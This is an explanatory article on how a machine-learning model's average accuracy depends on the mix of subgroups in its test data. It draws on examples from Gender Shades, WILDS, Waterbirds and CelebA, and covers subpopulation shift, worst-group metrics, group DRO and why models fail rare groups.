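# Average accuracy, rare subgroups and changes in who uses a model

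## What do average accuracy, subgroups and distribution shift mean?

Average accuracy is the fraction of test cases that a machine-learning model answers correctly. It is usually the main figure reported for a model. It depends on how well the model does on each kind of case and on how many cases of each kind the test contains, so an evaluator can change the average by changing the mix of cases, even if the model stays the same.

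### Training, testing and loss

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or a photographed face as male or female. Its developers fit it to training data, which are inputs paired with their correct answers, called labels. They then measure its performance on test data, which are other labelled inputs that they kept out of the fitting. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses "test" more broadly, for the data in the environment where the classifier will be used. A test set is meant to represent that environment but sometimes does so poorly.

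Loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. In its simplest form, 0/1 loss, a right answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores 1, so the average loss is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus that. Developers mostly train on a smoother loss, which also penalises a right answer given with low confidence, because 0/1 loss has no slope for a training algorithm to follow. Standard training, technically called empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model parameters that minimise the average loss over the training data. Every training example counts once, so a group with 1% of the examples supplies 1% of the terms in that average.

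### The average as a weighted sum

A subgroup, or group for short, is a part of the population or the data that shares an attribute. This can be sex, age, ethnicity or almost any other attribute. In the ten data sets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected in *WILDS*, a benchmark for testing models under changed conditions, the groups include regions of the world in satellite images and individual reviewers on Amazon. *DEPART* (2026) treats languages as groups and finds that the average score of large language models is nearly twice as high for its Class 5 languages, which have the most resources on the web, as for its Class 1 languages, which have few. Researchers also define groups by combining an attribute with the right answer, as in Waterbirds, a widely used set of bird pictures with altered backgrounds. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) count just 56 images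 in the smallest Waterbirds group, out of 4,795 for training.

The group mix is the share of each group in a data set or among a system's users. Write p for a group's share and a for the model's accuracy on that group. If every case belongs to exactly one of k groups, then

average accuracy = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₖaₖ, where the shares p₁ to pₖ add up to 1.

The same sum works for error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial services that classify a face as male or female. Microsoft's service got 20.8% of darker-skinned women wrong, 6.0% of darker-skinned men, 1.7% of lighter-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. These groups made up 21.3%, 25.0%, 23.3% and 30.3% of the test faces, which gives

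0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 ≈ 6.3.

The overall error in the study was 6.3%, or 93.7% accuracy. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the faces but accounted for 4.4 of the 6.3 percentage points of error.

The sum is correct only if the groups don't overlap and their shares are counted in the metric's units, such as words for word error rate. Groups often do overlap. In the collection of online comments that Koh and colleagues adapted for their benchmark, one comment can mention both Black people and Christians, so adding up the groups would count it twice. As an example of the units problem, *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) gives word error rates for a speech recogniser on 26,417 utterances from seven ethnic groups, with an aggregate of 21.6%. Weighting each group's rate by its number of utterances gives 21.4%, presumably because the metric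 counts words and some groups' utterances are longer.

A group can be common in the test data and still have the highest error rate. In the speech test, Black speakers were the largest group, with 7,799 utterances, and had the highest error rate, 27.2%. Native Hawaiian speakers supplied only 969 utterances and had the lowest rate, 13.4%. Test results alone don't show how much of the *training* data came from each group.

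### Somebody chose the mix

Whoever builds a test set chooses its mix of groups, even if unintentionally. When Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the subjects of IJB-A, a face benchmark that the US government released in 2015 and meant to be geographically diverse, they found that 59.4% were lighter-skinned men and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. They then built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They looked for parliaments with many women and populations at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. If the error rate of Microsoft's service for each group stayed the same, its average error would be about 2.2% with IJB-A's mix, compared with 6.3% on their test set. Neither figure is the service's error rate in actual use, because neither mix matches that of its customers.

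The mix of groups in a dataset often depends on who is easy to reach. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give the example of a social science sample that has too many students from the researcher's own university, who are easy to survey, and few or no prisoners, who are hard to reach. In other cases, researchers choose the mix deliberately. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, ran a simulation in which two majority groups each made up 45% of the training data and two minority groups 5% each, and then tested on all four groups at 25% each. A balanced test like this is good for comparing groups, but it correctly forecasts average accuracy in use only if the users are balanced too.

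### A changed mix and a changed group

Subpopulation shift is a change in the mix of groups while the distribution of cases within each group stays the same. In Koh and colleagues' notation, each group d has a fixed distribution P_d over inputs and right answers. The training data are a mixture of these distributions with weights q_d, and the test data are a mixture of the same distributions with different weights. A model that hasn't been retrained therefore keeps the same accuracy on each group, apart from sampling noise, and only the p's in the sum change.

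Amos Storkey described much the same thing in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. He called it source component shift and thought it might be the most common kind of dataset shift. One of his examples is the traffic on a university's computer network, which varies over the year because different groups of students are present or away, even though each group may use the network as before.

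Within-group change is a change in the cases inside a group, or in how their features relate to the right answer. In another example from Storkey's chapter, a camera moves from a well-lit place to a badly lit one. The same people may walk past in the same proportions, but their pictures look different, and a model's accuracy on any of the groups may change. The a's in the sum then change, even if the p's stay the same.

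In practice, rare subgroups and distribution shift often occur together. In one of the WILDS data sets, a model is trained on satellite images from before 2013 and tested, region by region, on images from 2016 onwards. The regions have very different numbers of images, and the buildings in each region changed between the two periods.

Which label fits can also depend on how the evaluator defines the groups. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. If the groups are cats and dogs, the images within each group have changed. If the groups are photographs and cartoons, the mix has changed from all photographs to all cartoons. The second description is accurate, but it doesn't much help someone whose test set contains no cartoons, because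 the sum then includes a term, accuracy on cartoons, that nobody has measured. Koh and colleagues treat groups that are absent from the training data as a separate problem, domain generalisation, while Yang and colleagues count them as a type of subpopulation shift.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Older terms classify changes by their effect on the input x and the correct answer y, without referring to groups. The general term, dataset shift, means that the joint distribution of x and y differs between training and use. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that researchers gave the same idea different names or used one name for different ideas, and proposed fixed definitions.

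In covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency while the probability of each answer given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. Storkey's example is a model that predicts lung cancer from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but not the risk for a person with given habits. In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the answers change in frequency while the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(x | y), stays the same. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, imagines a spam filter trained on mail that is half spam, then used on mail that is one-tenth spam. In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes. If people start to treat newsletters as junk, the right answer for the same message changes.

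Subpopulation shift can take any of these forms, depending on what defines the groups. If the groups are the classes, a change in their proportions is label shift. If the model can identify the group from the input, as it usually can with the language of a text, and the right answer for a given input stays the same, a change in the groups' proportions is covariate shift.

The awkward situation is a group that leaves no clear trace in the input. Suppose one community uses a certain word as an insult and another uses it as a greeting, and a moderation model sees only the text. Over the whole population,

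P(y | x) = the sum over groups g of P(g | x) × P(y | x, g).

If the second community grows, P(g | x) changes, and so does the overall chance that a comment with that word is abusive. In the pooled data, this looks like concept shift, even though neither community has changed how it talks. Change within a group can also be a covariate, label or concept shift, confined to that group. For example, the dim camera changes the inputs, and a new rule about what counts as abuse changes the correct answers.

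### Measures that look past the average

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Equal-weight accuracy is the mean of the group accuracies, with each group counted equally whatever its size. Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a metric separately for each group. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, call the idea conceptually simple but warn that design choices influence the results.

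Microsoft's face classifier had an average accuracy of 93.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 79.2%. Its equal-weight accuracy works out to 92.9%, close to the average because the test set was nearly balanced. Average and equal-weight accuracy are the same on a perfectly balanced test, so what Yang and colleagues call "adjusted accuracy", defined as accuracy on a group-balanced data set, is the same quantity that Kim and colleagues call mean group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy can still be far below both. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, when the majority groups made up 90% of the training data, TabPFN, a pretrained model for data in tables, had an equal-weight accuracy of about 66% and a worst-group accuracy of about 31%.

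Worst-group accuracy is the lowest average accuracy that subpopulation shift, a change in the mix of groups, could cause if the groups themselves stay the same. Average accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them, and it equals the lowest only when all the weight is on that group.

### How the concern arose

Statisticians and engineers knew well before 2018 that a model can do worse on data unlike its training data, and a 2006 workshop at a machine-learning conference led to the volume with Storkey's chapter. *Gender Shades* showed the problem in products on sale. Buolamwini and Gebru found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, in services whose overall accuracy ran from 87.9% to 93.7%. In 2021, the WILDS benchmark, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning,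 gave researchers a common set of realistic tests, several of them scored by the worst group. On its online comments, a standard model for detecting abuse averaged 92.2% but scored 56.0% on its worst group. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) raises the same concern about the leaderboards that rank language models. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who now report results by task domain, product line or user segment, and who struggle to get enough graded answers for each.

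## How does a change in the group mix lower average accuracy?

For a fixed model, subpopulation shift changes only the shares in the weighted sum. Write p′ for a group's new share and keep p for the old one. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives

change in average accuracy = (p′₁ − p₁)a₁ + (p′₂ − p₂)a₂ + … + (p′ₖ − pₖ)aₖ.

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so one group's share can grow only if another's shrinks. The resulting change in average accuracy therefore depends on the differences between group accuracies, not on their overall level. For example, a model that gets 80% right in every group averages 80% under any mix. An evaluator can use the formula to forecast the effect of a known change in the mix. Finding the cause of an observed fall is harder, because the group accuracies may have changed too.

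### An example with two groups

Suppose a model answers 96% of cases correctly in a common group and 60% in a rare one. If the rare group's share is s, the average in per cent is

96(1 − s) + 60s = 96 − 36s.

When the rare group's share is 5%, average accuracy is 94.2%. When its share is 30%, the average is 85.2%, nine points lower, even though the model hasn't changed. Each percentage point increase in the rare group's share lowers the average by 0.36 points, and the average drops below 90% once that share passes one sixth.

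At a 5% share, the rare group accounts for 2.0 of the 5.8 points of error, and at 30% it accounts for 12.0 of 14.8. A different model with 94.2% accuracy on both groups would have the same average on the first test, but its average wouldn't fall when the mix changed. Someone who sees only the first average can't tell which of the two models they have.

Average accuracy rises if the growing group is easy for the model. If the rare share fell from 30% back to 5%, the average would rise nine points, and a team that watched only the average might think it had improved the model.

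### How large the change can be, and in which direction

In their October 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues prove a general limit on the change. They state it for average loss, which covers the error rate, so it holds for accuracy too. They measure the size of the mix change by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in share. Put more simply, it is the total share that moves from shrinking groups to growing ones. In the example above it is 0.25. The limit is

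size of the change in average accuracy ≤ share moved × (highest group accuracy − lowest group accuracy).

The proof is short. Take the groups that grow and average their accuracies, weighting each by the share it gained. Do the same for the groups that shrink, weighting each by the share it lost. The change in the overall average is then exactly

share moved × (mean accuracy of the growing groups − mean accuracy of the shrinking groups).

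Neither mean can lie outside the range of the group accuracies, so their difference can't exceed that range. The exact version also shows that the average falls when the model is less accurate, on average, in the groups that gain share than in the groups that lose it. With only two groups, the size of the change always equals the limit, as in the example, where 0.25 × 36 = 9.

With three or more groups it is easy to get the direction wrong. Suppose the accuracies are 96%, 80% and 60% and the shares are 70%, 15% and 15%, for an average of 88.2%. The middle group now grows to 25% while the hardest one shrinks to 5%. The growing group is below average, but the overall average rises to 90.2%, because the cases it displaces were harder still. If the middle group had instead taken those ten points of share from the easiest group, the average would have fallen to 86.6%. It isn't enough to know that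 a hard group is growing. The evaluator also needs to know which groups are shrinking. (If all the others shrink in proportion, the average falls whenever the growing group's accuracy is below the current average.)

The limit is useful when an evaluator knows little about the individual groups. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, going from the training mix (two groups at 45% and two at 5%) to the balanced test mix moves 40% of the cases from the common groups to the rare ones. The model's worst-group accuracy was about 31%, and no group can score above 100%, so the groups' accuracies differ by at most about 69 points. Average accuracy can therefore fall by at most 40% of that gap, or about 28 points.

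A developer usually can't control who uses a model, but can try to narrow the gaps in accuracy between groups. Kim and colleagues tried this on five data sets, on subjects such as income, credit default and taxi trips. They defined four groups at a time by combining a yes-or-no attribute with the right answer. Averaged over the data sets, TabPFN had an equal-weight accuracy of 73.75% and a worst-group accuracy of 47.94%. They then retrained 0.016% of its parameters to reduce the loss of the worst-off groups, which they estimated by clustering, and the two figures rose to 79.31% and 72.57%. The difference between the two figures is the most accuracy a model can lose when the mix moves away from equal shares, and it shrank from 25.8 points to 6.7. On a separate set of income data, with training and testing inside one US state, worst-group accuracy rose less, from 66.80% to 71.06%, and equal-weight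 accuracy fell slightly, from 79.64% to 79.21%.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Researchers often study these effects on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, which *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) still lists among the standard benchmarks. The training data in each contain a spurious correlation, a link between some feature and the right answer that doesn't hold everywhere.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water (oceans and natural lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds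 are on land, so a model can do well by relying mostly on the background.

CelebA is an older collection of celebrity faces that Sagawa and colleagues adapted for the same purpose. The model predicts whether a person is blond, and the spuriously linked feature is sex. Only about 6% of the blond people in the training pictures are men. The group sizes below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024), and the shares are calculated from them.

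| Group | Training pictures | Share of training | Test pictures | Share of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Waterbirds* | | | | |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 38.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 11.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 11.1% |
| *CelebA* | | | | |
| Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 | 48.9% |
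| Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 | 37.7% |
| Woman, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 | 12.4% |
| Man, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 | 0.9% |

The test mix of Waterbirds differs from its training mix. Sagawa and colleagues made the pictures themselves, so they could put half of each kind of bird on each background in the test set. A 95/5 split would have left only about 64 test pictures of waterbirds on land, too few for a good estimate. They didn't have this option with CelebA and had to use the 180 blond men available. Of the four benchmarks of this kind in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Waterbirds is the only one whose mix changes between training and testing.

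As a result, the "average accuracy" that researchers report on Waterbirds is usually a weighted average, not the fraction of test pictures that the model got right. Sagawa and colleagues compute the accuracy on each group and weight the groups by their shares of the *training* data, so one test picture of a landbird on land counts about 18 times as much as one of a waterbird on land. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses the same definition. This convention is reasonable because it estimates how the model would do on new pictures with the training mix. But a reader who takes the number for a plain test score will think that the model did this well on a test where half the birds were on the unusual background.

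### The same models under different mixes

In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) scored trained models under a range of group mixes. They used ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, and averaged the results over five training runs for each method. They changed the mix by reweighting the group accuracies, so they needed no new pictures.

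On Waterbirds, the model with standard training has an average accuracy of 98.08% under the training mix and 88.09% when the groups are weighted equally. Its accuracy on its worst group is 70.65%. Going from the training mix to the equal one moves 48% of the cases out of the landbirds-on-land group and into the others. Since group accuracies range from 70.65% to at most 100%, this shift can lower the average by at most 14.1 points, and it actually lowers it by 10.0.

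On CelebA, switching to the equal mix moves a smaller share of the cases (35%), but average accuracy falls further, by about 14 points, from 95.33% to 81.18%. Accuracy varies more between the CelebA groups, and the worst group's is only 44.89%.

Equal weights and the worst group are both rather special cases, and few developers expect to meet exactly either one. To cover the mixes in between, Wei and colleagues define the δ-worst accuracy (δ is the Greek letter delta). It is the lowest average accuracy that the model could have under any mix within a distance δ of a chosen reference mix:

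δ-worst accuracy = the minimum of w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ over all mixes w with D(w, r) ≤ δ.

Here r is the reference mix, and D measures how far w is from it. Wei and colleagues use the equal mix for r and the Kullback–Leibler divergence for D. This divergence is the sum over groups of wᵢ ln(wᵢ/rᵢ), and it is zero when the two mixes are identical. With δ = 0, the measure is therefore equal-weight accuracy. When δ is large enough to allow a mix of only one group, the measure is worst-group accuracy. With four groups, δ must be at least ln 4, or about 1.39, to allow this.

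With four groups that start out equal, a δ of 0.05 lets one group grow from 25% to about 39% of the cases if the other three shrink equally. A δ of 0.1 lets it reach about 46%, 0.2 about 55% and 0.5 about 73%.

An evaluator needs only the group accuracies to compute the measure. If δ is below the point where the least favourable mix contains only the worst group, that mix gives each group a weight proportional to rᵢ exp(−aᵢ/λ), which gives harder groups more weight. A computer can adjust the number λ until the mix is exactly δ away from the reference. An evaluator who has a forecast of the real users can use it as the reference instead of the equal mix.

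The table shows Wei and colleagues' results for standard training and for group DRO, which minimises the highest loss among the named groups instead of the average loss.

| Accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mix | 98.08 | 93.03 | 95.33 | 92.59 |
| Equal weights (δ = 0) | 88.09 | 91.67 | 81.18 | 90.95 |
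| δ = 0.05 | 84.31 | 91.23 | 73.78 | 90.18 |
| δ = 0.1 | 82.71 | 91.06 | 70.53 | 89.89 |
| δ = 0.2 | 80.51 | 90.83 | 65.97 | 89.53 |
| δ = 0.5 | 76.65 | 90.44 | 57.82 | 88.97 |
| Worst group | 70.65 | 89.85 | 44.89 | 88.21 |

A small departure from the equal mix, with a δ of 0.05, lowers the standard models' average accuracy by 3.8 points on Waterbirds and 7.4 on CelebA. In both cases, that is about a fifth of the way from equal-weight to worst-group accuracy. After that, the drop grows more slowly than δ. Near the reference mix, the divergence grows with the square of the change in shares, so doubling δ makes the drop only about 1.4 times as large.

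The Waterbirds training mix is about 0.65 away from the equal mix, further than any of the δ values in the table, but it gives more weight to the groups on which the standard model does well. The same model would score 76.65%, more than 21 points below its usual reported accuracy, on some mixes that are closer to equal than the training mix is.

The size of the fall depends on the model as well as the data set. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) tested fixed models on six group mixes. For Waterbirds, they resampled the test pictures so that the share in which bird and background matched ranged from 95% to 50%. Across four image networks and the two data sets, worst-group accuracy with standard training ranged from 20% to 84%. Their ResNet-50, which had deliberately simple training with only the last layer refitted, reached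 51.0% on its worst Waterbirds group, about 20 points less than in the results of Wei and colleagues. A single published fall on Waterbirds is therefore not a good guide to how much accuracy another model would lose.

### When the ranking reverses

Under the training mix of Waterbirds, standard training's average accuracy is about five points higher than group DRO's. When the groups are weighted equally, its average is 3.6 points lower, and its accuracy on the worst group is 19.2 points lower. The 3.6-point gap is much larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.90 points for standard training and 0.22 for group DRO. Wei and colleagues compared eight methods on Waterbirds, and standard training ranked first under the training mix and last on every other measure in the table.

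Average accuracy is a weighted sum, so it changes in a straight line as the mix moves steadily from one set of shares to another. From the training mix to the equal mix, the standard model loses 9.99 points and the group DRO model loses 1.36, so the standard model's lead shrinks by 8.63 points. That lead starts at 5.05 points, and 5.05 / 8.63 ≈ 0.59, so group DRO overtakes the standard model about 59% of the way to the equal mix. At that point, waterbirds on land make up about 15% of the pictures and landbirds on water about 16%, and both models average 92.2%.

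On CelebA, the standard model starts with a smaller lead, 2.74 points, and loses it faster. The two models have the same average accuracy about 22% of the way to the equal mix, when blond men are about 6% of the pictures. That is still seven times their share of the training data, and whether such an increase is likely depends on where the model will be used.

A developer who is confident that the mix in use will stay close to the training mix has good reason to prefer the standard model. Under the training mix, the standard model makes about 19 errors per thousand Waterbirds pictures, compared with 70 for group DRO. If the developer expects the mix to change, the choice depends on how far and in which direction.

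Developers can also shift the balance between average and worst-group accuracy without retraining the network. Wei and colleagues propose multiplying the trained model's score for one class by a constant, which makes the model more or less likely to choose that class. On CelebA, this raised the standard model's worst-group accuracy from 44.89% to 79.44% and its equal-weight accuracy from 81.18% to 89.05%, but lowered its accuracy under the training mix from 95.33% to 90.67%. On Waterbirds, the same kind of adjustment raised worst-group accuracy only from 70.65% to 77.14%, well below the 89.85% for group DRO, and hardly changed accuracy under the training mix.

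## Why do models fail rare groups while their average stays high?

Standard training gives every example equal weight, so a small group has little influence on the result. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. A change to the model that lowers their average loss by one unit still raises the overall training loss if it raises the average loss on the other 4,739 pictures by more than about 0.012 units.

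A model is less accurate on a rare group when that group needs a different rule, has too few examples to learn from, or has inputs that contain less information about the answer. Being a small share of the data does not lower a group's accuracy by itself. If the same features gave the right answer in every group, a model that fitted the common groups would also do well on the rare one.

### A shortcut that works for the majority

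In Waterbirds, a rule that looks only at the background gets 95% of the training pictures right and every picture in the two rare groups wrong. A rule that looks only at the bird would need an error rate below 5% to be more accurate on the training pictures, and the bird is harder to recognise than the background.

Text datasets contain shortcuts too. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used words such as "never" and "nothing" to make a contradiction, so a negation word is a good clue that the pair is contradictory. The clue is wrong when the second sentence contains a negation but follows from the first, as in only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs in the version that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues used.

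*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that there can be a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its test loss, so using the shortcut can improve average results on data like the training data. Choosing between models by their average accuracy doesn't correct the problem. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), classifiers tuned for overall validation accuracy did consistently poorly on minority groups. Their performance on these groups suffered less when the misleading feature was complex, as sex is in the CelebA photographs.

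### Perfect in training, poor in testing

A model can do well on a rare group's training examples and still fail on new examples from that group, so the group's low weight in the average can't be the whole explanation. Sagawa and colleagues found this in 2019. They started with networks pretrained on large general data sets, using ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA and the language model BERT for MultiNLI. They then trained these further on each task with the standard method, for 300 passes through the Waterbirds data, 50 through CelebA and 20 through MultiNLI.

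By the end of training, accuracy on the training data was at least 99.9% in every group. On test data, worst-group accuracy was well below the average: 60.0% against 97.3% on Waterbirds, 41.1% against 94.8% on CelebA, and 65.7% against 82.5% on MultiNLI. The models had memorised the rare training examples without learning patterns that worked reliably on new examples of the same kind. For example, a large network can fit a picture of a gull in a forest using incidental details that don't help it classify other gulls in forests.

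It is harder to explain why the network doesn't learn to recognise the bird, which would fit both the rare and the common groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, propose that training tends towards the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. They analyse a linear model whose inputs have three parts: a core feature that depends on the right answer, a spurious feature that depends on something like the background, and many noise features that differ from one example to the next. This model can fit the training data perfectly in two ways.

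- It can use the spurious feature. This fits the majority, and the model has to memorise only the minority examples.
- It can use the core feature. If that feature is noisy, it gives the wrong answer for some fraction of *all* the examples, and the model has to memorise those.

To memorise an example, the model puts a large weight on that example's noise. Each memorised example therefore adds to the sum of the squared weights, written ‖w‖². If n is the number of training examples, n_min the number in the minority groups and σ² the size of the noise, then

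‖w‖² with the spurious feature ≤ a + b × n_min / σ²

‖w‖² with the core feature ≥ c × n / σ²

where a, b and c are constants. Among all the solutions that fit the data with a given margin, the standard training algorithm for this kind of model heads for the one with the smallest ‖w‖². When n_min is a tiny fraction of n, that solution uses the spurious feature.

The resulting theorem is that a large enough model misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group, while a model without noise features can keep that error below a quarter. The proof requires at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, but the pattern was similar in simulations with a 90% majority. The best small model there had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and large models levelled off at around 55%. When the groups were equal in size, large models did better on the worst group than small ones.

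In these experiments, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues gave small groups extra weight so that every group counted equally in the training loss, but this didn't help the large models. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit every training picture had more than 60%. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest did help. This left only 3.4% of the CelebA pictures, and a large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The result is good evidence for their explanation, because when the groups are the same size, using the shortcut no longer reduces how much the network has to memorise.

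A spurious correlation may not do lasting damage if the model cannot memorise its training examples. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) simulated a task like telling cows from camels, with a background that matched the animal in 90% of the training examples. Without noise specific to each example, a model trained in the standard way learned the background first, then shifted to the animal once it had little left to gain on the majority. With such noise, the model memorised the exceptions and its training loss fell to zero, which left no training signal to shift it to the animal. For real Waterbirds pictures, they estimated that a model's confidence in the right answer for a training picture depended more on having trained on that picture when it showed a waterbird on land than when it showed one on water.

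You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for where in the network this happens. They switched off up to three channels (small sets of weights that act together) of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Training accuracy changed by up to 12.0 points in the rare groups and by at most 2.2 points in the common ones, so a few channels seem to matter a lot for the rare examples. However, the network classified only 47.8% of landbirds on water correctly in training, and 35.7% in testing. Memorisation can explain the 12-point gap between those figures but not the low training accuracy, which is more likely due to the group's small weight in the average.

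### Minimising the loss of the worst group

An obvious response is to change what training minimises. Distributionally robust optimisation, the general method behind group DRO, starts with a set of test distributions that might occur and minimises the highest average loss over that set. In group DRO, the set contains every possible mix of the named groups. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g of a model with parameters θ, the aim is

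minimise over θ: the maximum over all mixes q of q₁L₁(θ) + … + qₖLₖ(θ).

The worst mix is always a single group, because a weighted average of losses can't exceed the largest of them. (If several groups tie, a mix of them is equally bad.) The objective therefore simplifies to

minimise over θ: the largest of L₁(θ), …, Lₖ(θ).

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it raises the weight of groups with high loss and then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. It needs a group label for every training example, but not for the cases the model is used on later.

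With ordinary settings, this mostly failed. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss even in its worst group, so training on the new objective can improve little. Worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1% on CelebA and rose by less than a point on MultiNLI, but it rose from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds.

Sagawa and colleagues then used strong regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. In one version they penalised large weights much more heavily, and in the other they stopped training early, after one pass through the image data or three through MultiNLI.

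| Test accuracy (%) | Average, standard | Average, group DRO | Worst group, standard | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, full training | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, heavy penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, full training | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, heavy penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
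| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, full training | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

When a model can no longer fit all of its training data, the choice of objective affects its accuracy on the worst group. On Waterbirds with early stopping, standard training had an average training accuracy of 86.2% but only 7.1% on the worst group. Group DRO reached 74.2% on its worst group in training.

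On CelebA with early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 63.3 points but lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points. Blond men, usually the worst group under standard training, are only 0.9% of the pictures, so even a 63.3-point gain for them adds only about half a point to the average. Losses in the other groups outweighed that half point.

Those 63 points somewhat overstate the benefit of group DRO, because early stopping also made the standard model worse. Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods more fairly by tuning both for worst-group accuracy. Group DRO then raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points respectively.

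### Too few examples, or too little information in each

Some of the gap can remain whatever the objective. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the expected error of a model on each group into three terms:

error on a group = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available inputs. Bias is the error from using a type of model that can't match the best predictor, as when a straight line has to fit a curve. Variance is the error that comes from the training examples the developer happened to collect. The split is useful because more examples reduce variance and a more suitable model reduces bias, but only new or better measurements reduce noise.

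Small groups tend to have high variance. Even with group DRO and a heavy penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Group DRO treats the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land as a faithful sample of all such pictures. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* questions this assumption, and shows that just splitting the same data differently into training and test sets can badly hurt existing robust methods.

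To judge whether more data would help, Chen and colleagues fit a curve to each group's error as its number of training examples n grows:

error ≈ α × n^(−β) + δ.

The first term shrinks as examples accumulate, leaving δ. If two groups have different values of δ because of noise, more data of the same kind will not close the gap. For instance, a hospital's records might leave out a test result that matters mainly for one group of patients. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care, accuracy for cancer patients varied by up to 20% between ethnic groups.

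Noise can also produce a gap when it is the same for everyone. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, give an example with unlimited data. The quantity to predict averages 1 in a common group and 4 in a group half its size. The model's only input is a measurement of that quantity with random error. The best straight-line prediction is 6/11 + 8/11 × the measurement, which pulls every estimate towards the overall mean of 2 because extreme measurements are partly due to random error. The overall mean is closer to the common group's mean, so the model overestimates that group by 0.27 on average and underestimates the rarer one by 0.55. The mean squared error is 0.64 for the common group and 0.90 for the rarer one. In real data, Khani and Liang found that adding noise widened the gap for crime rates and school grades, where the groups had different distributions,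 but not for law students' grades, where the distributions were similar.

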